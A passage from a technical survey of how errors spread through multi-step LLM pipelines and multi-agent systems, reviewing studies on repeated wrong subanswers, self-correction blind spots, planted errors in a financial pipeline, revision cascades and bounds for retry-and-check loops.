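The source passages let a parent check a subanswer against evidence as well as its own knowledge. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models do this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, put its wrong answer back into the conversation as an earlier reply, and varied how much evidence came with it. The table shows how often four open models repeated the wrong answer, as a percentage of responses that gave a definite answer.

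| Passages supplied | "My best guess is …, but I'm not sure" | "The answer is …" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 95.2 |
| On the topic, but without the answer | 58.6 | 81.8 |
| Some of the evidence, but without the answer | 29.5 | 53.2 |

The high rates without passages are unsurprising, since the experimenters chose questions that the models got wrong on their own. When some evidence was present, models repeated a confidently worded answer nearly twice as often as a hedged one. A pipeline that removes hedges from a subanswer before passing it on may therefore make errors harder to catch. Pagadala and colleagues note that the comparison is not purely causal, because the wording also affects how often a model gives a definite answer.

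Models also differed in how often they declined to answer. When given passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma abstained in 58 percent of responses, while Nemotron, an Nvidia model, abstained in under 1 percent. Abstaining keeps a wrong answer from reaching the next step, but leaves that step without the answer it needs.

Even passages that contained the right answer did not remove the influence of the wrong one. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when a confident wrong answer came before the passages than when it received the same passages alone. *IterSynth* (2026) describes how this can happen in a search agent that keeps a running summary. When the agent accepted a wrong source in an early summary, it sometimes misread correct evidence it found later. The paper suggests checking new evidence for contradictions with the summary.

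Another solution is to hide the subanswers from the final step. Diehl and Lim's *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (September 2026) describes an agent that reads paragraphs one at a time, keeps a list of its conclusions and a list of what it still needs to find, and uses both to choose what to read next. A separate call then answers the original question using only the text of the paragraphs, without the lists or the agent's proposed answer.

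This final call cannot catch a wrong subanswer because its input doesn't include any subanswers. It solves the task from scratch with better evidence. An earlier error can affect the result only indirectly, by sending the agent to the wrong paragraphs.

Diehl and Lim compared their method with three others on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. In the baseline, the agent answers as soon as it decides it has read enough. *Agentic SSR* checks the reasoning behind every action and sometimes revises it. *Reflexion* starts again after a wrong answer, using written notes on what went wrong, for up to five attempts. The table shows F1 scores.

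| Model and dataset | Baseline | Agentic SSR | Reflexion | Evidence-Inference Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 41.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 59.5 | 65.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 74.9 |
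| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 57.5 |

The method scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than the baseline, 10.6 to 29.1 higher than Agentic SSR and 1.1 to 15.9 higher than Reflexion. The 1.1-point difference could be due to chance. The experimenters also stopped Reflexion as soon as its answer matched the answer key, an advantage it would not have in a real pipeline. The method averaged about 5 model calls per question, compared with 12 for Reflexion and 35 for Agentic SSR.

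The method beat the baseline partly because the baseline more often formatted its answers in a way the scoring program couldn't read. On questions where both methods gave readable answers, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 30.7 points.

To isolate the effect of the final call, Diehl and Lim ran a separate test in which the agent searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs and proposed an answer, which they compared with the answer from the fresh final call. In 909 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, the fresh call changed 254 answers to exact matches with the answer key and replaced 33 that had already matched with answers that did not. In 409 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, it gained 55 matches and lost 20. Some of these changes may be differences in wording, but the lost matches show that the fresh call can also discard a correct answer.

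One of their examples shows why catching an error isn't always enough. The Agentic SSR agent was asked for the aunt of a medieval earl. By the last turn, it had read that his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister. All three checks on that turn rejected the agent's account of the facts but did not agree on a correction, so the procedure changed nothing and the agent submitted an unrelated woman's name.

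Starting afresh from the passages has limits too. In the main test, between 18 and 37 percent of answers, depending on the model and dataset, did not match the answer key even though the agent had read every necessary paragraph. The passages must also fit into the final prompt.

### When a wrong subanswer becomes a false premise

A wrong subanswer often changes the next subquestion. Suppose a pipeline wrongly identifies George II as the king who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763. If it inserts only his name, the next subquestion is "What year did George II die?", which is a sensible question with a correct answer. If it also keeps the description, the subquestion becomes "What year did George II, who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, die?" This question has a false premise, so a model that flags false premises could catch the error.

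Small open models often don't notice a wrong subanswer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked five models directly whether the premises of 1,000 Reddit questions were sound. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sound from unsound questions, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The fifth scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. When they weren't asked about the premise, the models answered both kinds of question equally fluently.

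Models are less likely to reject a false claim when a question assumes it more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested this at five levels of strength. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to false claims at the weakest and strongest levels.

| Model | Weakest assumption | Strongest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, without extended reasoning | 74.7 | 36.5 |
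| Qwen3 8B, with extended reasoning | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 78.8 | 29.6 |

Extended reasoning helped Qwen3 8B, but its accuracy still fell by 25 points. A pipeline that inserts an earlier answer into the next subquestion usually states that answer as fact, so its subquestions are probably near the strong end of this scale. Larger models may do better, but Yang and colleagues' results for leading models suggest that they also accept many false claims.

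### A model's own errors and other people's

A pipeline can present the same wrong subanswer to a model as the model's own output or as input. In self-ask, "George II" appears in the model's own transcript, while in a pipeline with separate calls it may appear in the user's part of the prompt.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this difference affects correction. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, then let the model continue. He defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

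1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent after its own, its blind spot is 65 percent. A blind spot of zero means the model is equally likely to reach the right answer in both cases.

The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not reason at length, and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial sums, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes from longer mathematical solutions. The models could often correct the same error when it came from a user, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

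Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most of the ordinary instruction datasets he examined contain almost no examples of a writer correcting their own mistake, while data written by reasoning models contains many. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89 percent on average. For Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, adding it raised accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 percent, compared with 89.4 percent when the model reasoned at length. These results fit Sinha and colleagues' findings on self-conditioning.

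Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot, because each agent receives the others' output as outside input. The benefit appears much smaller for natural errors. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The low rate supports the suspicion that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones.

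Presenting an error as the user's can even lower accuracy further if the user insists on it. When Pagadala and colleagues had a user write "I'm certain the answer is …" and ask for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points, about twice the drop after a confident statement from the model itself. Both the speaker and the wording changed, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the larger drop. But it suggests a pipeline should not present earlier answers as claims the next step has to confirm.

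Inserted errors can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to their content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models on 600 problems that all of them had solved. Both mistakes and changes in style could impair recovery. A model that fails after an inserted error may therefore be failing partly because the inserted text doesn't read like its own.

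### Finding the mistake in a finished solution

Sometimes a parent receives a whole chain of work and has to find the first wrong step. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, models that reviewed a finished program did barely better than chance. Yet the agents could fix many mistakes they had not noticed. When told only that a check had failed, not where, they repaired a third to a half of the failures in one round. Restarting them without this message did not help.

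Judging individual steps is also difficult, and a checker can both miss wrong steps and flag correct ones. On one reasoning sample in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), two detection methods each found 69 percent of the wrong steps, and between 18 and 25 percent of the steps they flagged were correct. A single sample is weak evidence of typical performance.

The final answer may also influence a checker. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites research in which model judges confirmed the answer instead of checking the steps. To test for this, the paper damages the reasoning but keeps the correct final answer, so a judge must examine the reasoning to reject the solution. A parent in a pipeline has the opposite problem, because the steps after a wrong subanswer may all be valid.

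A model may contain information about an error that does not affect its output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserts a wrong result into multi-step mathematics problems and recalculates every later step from it, so the rest of the chain is consistent with the mistake. The paper reports that *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect errors that the model's confidence does not reveal.

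### The cost of false alarms

A parent that checks subanswers more strictly will catch more errors, but it will also reject more correct subanswers. In the earlier example with s = 0.95 and r = 0.2, accuracy in a long chain settled at 0.80. Suppose stricter checking doubles r to 0.4 but lowers s to 0.90 because the parent more often replaces a correct subanswer with a wrong one. Accuracy would still settle at 0.80.

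Stricter checking lowers accuracy in shorter chains, from 0.91 to 0.85 after two steps and from 0.86 to 0.81 after four. Most subanswers early in a chain are correct, so a check has few errors to catch and many chances to reject a correct subanswer.

Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of r, the rate at which steps recover from wrong inputs, to 1 − s, the rate at which steps go wrong after right inputs. If checking doubles r, accuracy rises only if 1 − s less than doubles.

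When most subanswers are right, the receiving step can flag more right ones than wrong ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 subanswers are right, and the step flags 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. It flags 30 wrong subanswers and 95 right ones, so 76 percent of the flagged subanswers are right. If the step replaces every flagged subanswer with its own, accuracy improves only if more than 76 percent of the replacements are right.

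False alarms can outweigh the benefit of checking. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested methods that help models reject questions with false premises. Across four benchmarks, these methods consistently lowered accuracy on questions with true premises. Overall accuracy fell on a realistic mix of the two kinds. The fact-checking component caused most of the loss in accuracy because it often rejected premises just because it couldn't verify them. In the coding study, a blind repair round also made agents 3 to 9 percentage points more likely to break something that had worked.

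Yang and colleagues found that models instructed to verify tool results adopted false content less often with all three tools and largely kept their accuracy when the results were right.

Whether a check helps also depends on how often the original answers are right. Diehl and Lim let a model decide whether to read up to two more paragraphs before answering again. Across 6,000 questions, this turned 211 wrong answers into exact matches and 83 exact matches into wrong answers, which raised the share of exact matches from 54 to 56 percent. That means it fixed about 7.7 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.6 percent of the right ones. If those rates held in a pipeline that was already right 90 percent of the time, the extra reading would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. It would raise accuracy only if the pipeline was initially right less than about 75 percent of the time.

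## How errors spread in multi-agent systems

Having several agents gives a pipeline more chances to catch a wrong subanswer that one step missed, but each agent also rewrites the text, which can hide the error. Two studies from 2026 followed errors through several handoffs and reached opposite conclusions. In Singh and Pawar's four-agent financial pipeline, errors became harder to detect as the text passed from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found that answers contained less unsupported material after each agent revised them.

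### Planted errors in a financial report

Singh and Pawar ran their pipeline on 140 questions about company filings. After the Researcher finished, they replaced two or three of its numbers per question with wrong ones, 346 in total. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Analyst, Writer and Reviewer then worked from the altered text.

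Two detectors checked each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which audited the output without reference data. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the output with the dataset's answers and evidence, and with the Researcher's original text. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each detector found.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
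| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop came at the first handoff, where the Analyst turns copied figures into growth rates and ratios. A reader has to work back to the figures behind a growth rate to check it. The Reviewer, which only edits, made little difference.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline hides errors, and that 82 of them (23.7 percent) remained undetected in the final report. But a detector also misses a wrong number if an agent has left it out. In a second version of the pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, the wrong number appeared in 96.8 percent of the Researcher's texts, 92.2 percent of the Analyst's, 65.9 percent of the Writer's and 60.7 percent of the final reports. Most of the loss occurred at the Writer, which probably omitted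 many figures for lack of space. Singh and Pawar do not report how many wrong numbers remained in the first version's reports, so some of the 82 may have been missing from the text.

The survival rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts planted numbers but not the errors that result from them. If the Writer omits the wrong cost figure but keeps a growth rate that the Analyst calculated from it, the report is still wrong, and that error is not counted.

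In the Researcher's text, Llama 3 70B found 51.4 percent of the errors and the stronger Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0 percent. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen would find 60 to 65 percent in the final report, projecting from GPT-4o's decline. They do not report how often the models flagged correct numbers, so part of Qwen's lead could come from flagging more numbers overall.

### A check at every handoff

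Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline: one without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was again a program that compared numbers with reference values, this time with a tolerance of 2 percent. When it rejected a number at a handoff, it attached a note telling the next agent to use the corrected figure.

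| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
| Planted errors corrected (%) | 26.6 | 26.3 | 54.0 |
| Reports free of planted errors (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end could not change the report, because no agent came after it. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is therefore probably chance variation between runs. The early checks could also trigger a correction, so the experiment did not test timing alone, although Singh and Pawar describe it as a comparison of the same tool used early or late. They did not test an end check that sent the report back to the Writer, which might also have removed many errors.

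They explain the weakness of late checks by saying that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. The third check, on the Writer's text, caught only 10.7 percent of errors, so they put the escape rate there at 89.3 percent. But these are percentages of all 346 errors, most of which were no longer in the text by then. The next table shows the share of remaining errors that each check caught, assuming that a check flags only errors that are present.

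| Check on the output of | Caught, % of all errors | Still in the text, % of all errors | Caught, % of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4 | 96.8 | 78 |
| Analyst | 51.7 | 70.2 | 74 |
| Writer | 10.7 | 24.6 | 43 |

Errors in prose were harder to catch, but the program still found more than two in five of them.

The table also shows that flagged errors often stayed in the pipeline. The first check flagged 75.4 percent of all errors, but 70.2 percent of all errors were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 45.6 percent were both flagged and still present. The Analyst may have kept using these numbers, or it may have quoted them while reporting the correction; these cases can't be distinguished by number matching.

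### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar propose a product rule for checks. If each check misses a certain share of errors, multiplying the shares should give the survival rate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The product, 10.6 percent, predicts how many errors pass all three checks. At least one check caught 76.9 percent of the errors, so 23.1 percent passed all three, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead compares the prediction with the measured survival rate of 16.2 percent and attributes the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted or rounded.

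The formula fails because the checks are not independent. About 85 errors passed the first check. If the other two had caught these errors at their usual rates, they would have caught about 48, but they caught about 5. All three checks were the same kind of program, working from reference values with the same tolerance, so when the first could not match a number, the others usually could not either. The first check had already flagged most of the errors that the second caught.

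Only 56 planted errors were left in the final reports, so at least 24 of the roughly 80 errors that no check caught disappeared anyway. The prediction is therefore fairly close to the survival rate partly because two mistakes offset each other. It overstates how many more errors the later checks catch, and it leaves out errors that agents drop unprompted. Singh and Pawar use the same formula to forecast a survival rate of 8 to 12 percent for a six-agent pipeline with checks. That forecast is probably too low if the extra checks repeat the first one.

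Errors in the same report also tended to persist or disappear together. Among the unchecked reports, 18.6 percent ended up with none of their planted errors, compared with the about 11 percent expected if each error had disappeared independently.

The checks at each handoff lowered the reports' internal consistency. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong number but the right one did not replace it, which left a gap in the report. Only one intervention rejected a correct value, so false alarms do not explain the drop. The model that scored consistency had no access to the filings, so a coherent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

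Few real pipelines could match these results, because the program had the correct numbers to compare with and every planted change to a dollar amount was at least 15 percent. Singh and Pawar note that they did not test changes under 5 percent.

### Natural errors in a chain of revisions

Jamshidi and colleagues asked models to write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. One model answered, and one or two others revised the answer in turn. Each reviser received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. The study covered 500 of these cascades, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In the main experiment, the models made the mistakes themselves.

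Each response was split into single factual claims. A program measured how closely each claim resembled a set of reference facts, a language model judged whether the claim was supported, and a weighted average of the two gave a *hallucination score* between 0 and 1. Responses were also scored for factual accuracy, defined as agreement with the reference facts.

| | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
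|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by about a third over three agents, while accuracy also fell slightly. The score is useful for comparing responses, but it is not the share of claims that were false. Responses with a score of 0.422 had an accuracy of 0.789, and the two figures add up to more than 1.

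Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next agent's response. The table shows what happened to the claims, in percent.

| What the next agent did | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Weakened it | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Kept it | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| Made it worse | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Deleted a claim | 10.6 | 12.1 |
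| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Correction was the most common outcome, but some of the improvement came from deletion, and agents also damaged correct claims. This helps explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score. Among the methods compared, the three-agent cascade had the lowest hallucination score (0.272) and also the lowest accuracy (0.769). A single model with retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score (0.352) but also higher accuracy (0.815).

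The main result also mixes the effect of revision with the effect of changing models. GPT-5.3's average score over all its responses matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's matches the average for third agents. GPT-5.3 therefore appears to have written first in every cascade, and Llama last in every three-agent cascade. A fall in score from the first agent to the third could mean only that Llama scores lower than GPT-5.3.

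A separate test of all six possible orders helps distinguish these effects. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, with two drafts to work from, the final score averaged 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. When Llama wrote last, the average was 0.27. On these figures, a little over half of the improvement came from revision and the rest from the choice of final model. Accuracy went the other way, at about 0.79 with GPT-5.3 last and 0.77 with Llama last.

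The score also depends on how it is calculated. Leaving out the division into claims raised the cascade's score from 0.272 to 0.338, although this step is part of the measurement and gives the agents no feedback. The topic affected scores more than the number of agents did. Average scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than between the first and third agents.

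Jamshidi and colleagues describe the score with an equation in which it levels off if the influence of earlier errors fades, as accuracy does in a chain with recovery. In their three-agent cascades, the average score fell by about 0.071 at the first handoff and 0.079 at the second, so it did not level off. Each position used a different model, so three points are too few to predict how a fourth agent would change the score.

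### Why the two studies disagree

The agents in the two studies have access to different information. Jamshidi and colleagues' second agent has the question and knows something about photosynthesis, so it can answer from scratch, much like the last step in the MuSiQue audit. Singh and Pawar's Analyst has only the Researcher's text, and it can't use general knowledge to determine whether Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion or $71.2 billion.

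The agents' jobs also differed. In the cascades, every agent wrote a version of the same answer, so a false claim kept its form and the next agent could compare it directly with the information it already had. In the financial pipeline, each agent turned the text into a different kind of output.

Singh and Pawar introduced errors themselves, often by changing a number but keeping it within a plausible range. Jamshidi and colleagues studied mistakes that models made, and had a model from another company revise them. Two models trained separately may not share a misconception, so the second may be able to correct the first.

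The two measures can also move in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose a first draft contains ten claims, four of them false, and a second agent corrects two of the four. The share of false claims falls from 40 to 20 percent, which looks like an improvement, but someone tracking the original errors would see that half survived and call that a serious failure.

Even so, the measures probably do not explain the whole disagreement. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline, when one agent's text contained a planted number, the next agent's text also contained it 95, 71 and 92 percent of the time at the three handoffs. In the cascades, agents kept or worsened a false claim in about 29 percent of the matched cases, or about half if we include claims they weakened or changed. These percentages have slightly different bases, but the gap is large.

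Neither study changed one of these features while holding the others fixed. Giving every agent in the financial pipeline the original filings would test the effect of access alone.

### Independent and supervised agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step combines their outputs. In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and reviews what they return. *Decentralized* agents debate with one another, and a *hybrid* team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents. The study used six benchmarks, covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, and gave each architecture roughly equal computation.

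Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams limit this to 4.4 times. Their table describes these numbers as *trace-level* factors, which come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records. They distinguish these factors from a task-level ratio and give no formula for them. The numbers could easily be mistaken for ratios of failure rates, because the paper's list of metrics defines error amplification as a team's failure probability divided by a single agent's.

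The average success rates show how different the two quantities are. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Architecture | Success rate (%) | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

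Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams failed about as often as the single agent. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here, because the single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time and even a team that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often.

A more general limit applies when the single agent rarely fails. If n workers each fail with probability p, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the probability that the team fails is at most n × p. The team can therefore fail at most n times as often as one worker, which is three times as often for the independent teams, since they had three workers. This limit assumes that each worker is as reliable as the single agent and that combining the workers' results adds no errors. Kim and colleagues gave each worker a smaller share of the computation, which may have made the workers less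 reliable, but the team's failure rate still could not exceed 1.87 times the single agent's.

The paper also reports that independent teams made 4.6 percent more factual errors than a single agent (a ratio of 1.05), while teams whose agents check one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer on average (a ratio of 0.77). Centralized teams have a trace-level factor of 4.4 even though they belong to the second group.

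These figures can all be right if the trace-level factor measures something in the agents' working, such as how much text an error affects. That factor can exceed n because one early mistake can affect many later lines. Most of the affected text might never reach the final answer, but then the factor of 17.2 does not support the paper's statement that individual mistakes cascade to the final output. Without a formula, we cannot tell what the factor measures, so we should not use it to predict how often a team will give a wrong answer.

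In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.66) once they included measures of efficiency and overhead, although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. They also used only five values for amplification, one for each architecture, and applied them to all six benchmarks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

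Their breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. Supervision helped most when an agent had forgotten something established earlier. The rate of these omissions was 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents, 8.3 percent for centralized teams and 24.1 percent for independent ones. Supervision helped less with numerical errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion, which fell from 20.9–24.1 percent to 18.3 percent. Hybrid teams had a higher rate of these numerical errors, 26.4 percent, and another 12.4 percent for coordination failures such as misread messages, so more contact between agents can also create errors.

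Whether a team helped also depended on the task. On a benchmark of financial questions, centralized teams succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. One agent could study the filings, another the news and a third the company's operations, so a mistake by one did not become an input for the others. On a Minecraft crafting benchmark, where every action changes the materials available for the next, success fell from 57 percent for a single agent to 28 percent for centralized teams and 17 percent for independent ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the fixed token budget, because agents that use tokens for messages have fewer left for reasoning. The drop therefore does not measure how far errors spread.

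### A model of adoption and decay

When agents exchange messages over several rounds, an error can reach the same agent many times and from several others. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this much as epidemiologists model an infection, tracking which agents have adopted a single false claim after each round. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

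Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim after round t. The model has two parameters. The *adoption rate* β is the probability that one agent holding the claim passes it to an agent that reads its messages, in one round. The *decay rate* δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it during a round, for whatever reason. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

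The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that have newly adopted it. The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying the expression after it over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The product is the probability that none of those agents passes the claim on, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one other agent holding the claim has a 0.37 probability of adopting it in that round. If it reads four such agents, the probability rises to 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84. An error that is not very persuasive can therefore still spread quickly if every agent reads it from several others.

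Xie and colleagues fitted the model to experiments with four layouts. The last column gives the average share of agents that held the claim at the end.

| Layout | Adoption rate β | Decay rate δ | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, around a hub | 0.670 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Layered, as a chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.920 |
| Layered, with links within each layer | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0.823 |
| Decentralized, as a mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 0.982 |

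The mesh had by far the lowest adoption rate per message, but almost all its agents ended up with the false claim. The chain had the highest rate, perhaps because an agent with a single source has nothing to compare it with. Decay was very low everywhere. At a rate of 0.025, an agent that holds the claim has about a 1 in 40 chance of dropping it each round, so extra rounds of discussion mostly spread the error.

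The centralized result can be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that centralized teams made fewer factual errors than a single agent, even though the two seem to conflict. An orchestrator can stop one worker's error by checking what it receives, but if it accepts the error, it sends it to every agent.

The model also gives a condition for a small error to grow at first:

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the *spectral radius* of the network, which measures how strongly its links reinforce one another. If each of n agents reads all the others, ρ is n − 1. In a mesh of five agents with the fitted values, the left-hand side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the decay rate of 0.025.

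This condition detects loops in which agents keep reinforcing an error, so it is of little use for a pipeline that runs in one direction. A chain without feedback has a spectral radius of zero and never meets the condition, however readily each agent adopts the claims of the one before it. Yet an error can still travel the whole chain. If each agent reads its predecessor's output once and adopts a false claim 92 percent of the time, the claim passes four handoffs in 0.92⁴, or 72 percent, of runs.

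The fitted curves follow the data closely, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism because the model has two free parameters and the curves mostly rise towards a ceiling. Xie and colleagues also tried an exponential formula, and the fitted β reached its maximum of 1 in three of the four layouts. With that formula, one agent can persuade another at most 63 percent of the time in a single round. This is too low for the chain, where the fit error was about 20 times larger.

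Both versions assume that each exposure is an independent chance to adopt the claim. But a model that has rejected a false claim because it has the correct information will probably reject it again. If agents have different information, the claim could spread quickly among some of them and never be adopted by the rest.

The experimenters also planted the false claim, so the fitted rates may not apply to errors that agents make themselves. If the claim is planted in an agent's instructions, the agent may repeat it because it is following those instructions, and a low decay rate is then little evidence about the agent's ability to notice a mistake. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, agents revising natural errors corrected 32 to 39 percent of the matched claims at a single handoff.

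### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Fixing a multi-agent system that has produced a wrong answer requires finding where the error began. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task built from logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the same idea as gold substitution.

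Language models did poorly at identifying the agent and step responsible for an error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. An agent usually acts many times in a run, so knowing which agent made the error still leaves many steps to check. These results come from models of early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

AgentHallu, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2026, sets a similar task for hallucinations. According to Singh and Pawar's summary, it confirms that errors from early stages dominate later failures. This makes the cause of a failure harder to find, because it may lie many steps before the failure becomes visible.

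Investigators often can't trace an error from the final report alone, so they need the output of every agent. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, at least one detector found 37 of the 346 planted errors in the Researcher's text, but neither found them in any later output. Another 31 were still detectable in the Analyst's text but not after that.

Even with complete logs, an error is difficult to follow through paraphrases. Singh and Pawar could search for a number because they had planted it, but a natural error has no record of its original value. Jamshidi and colleagues linked claims by similarity in meaning, which could treat a heavily reworded claim as deleted or match it with the wrong one. Recording the source of each claim while the system runs would avoid some of this work. Xie and colleagues do this with a graph that traces claims from message to message.

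People seem to find it easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But knowing that a run failed because an agent ignored a message doesn't identify the message. To confirm that a step caused the failure, an investigator still needs gold substitution, preferably over several runs, since the later agents may produce a different result each time.

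## Checks, retries and votes between steps

Most of the pipelines described so far pass on each output unchecked. A developer can instead check every result before the next step uses it, and have the model try again if the result fails. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of steps right, and a check accepts every right result but only a tenth of the wrong ones. About 1.1 percent of the accepted results are then wrong. Errors still compound, but at roughly a tenth of the rate, so the model has a slightly better than even chance of getting through 62 steps without an error, compared with 6 steps without the check.

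### Retrying until a result passes

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyses a loop of this kind. The model generates a candidate for the next step from the results kept so far, and a check accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again from the same results. The loop keeps the first candidate that passes and moves to the next step. If every attempt allowed for a step fails, the task stops.

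The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the loop finishes with every kept result right:

probability ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

N is the number of steps, and R is the maximum number of attempts at each step. At every step whose earlier results are all correct, the check rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is at most α. 1 − ρ^R is the chance that at least one of R candidates passes, and 1 − α is the chance that the one that passes is correct. Their product replaces step accuracy in the product rule. The bound assumes that attempts at the same step are independent. It is a worst case because it ignores runs that recover from a wrong result.

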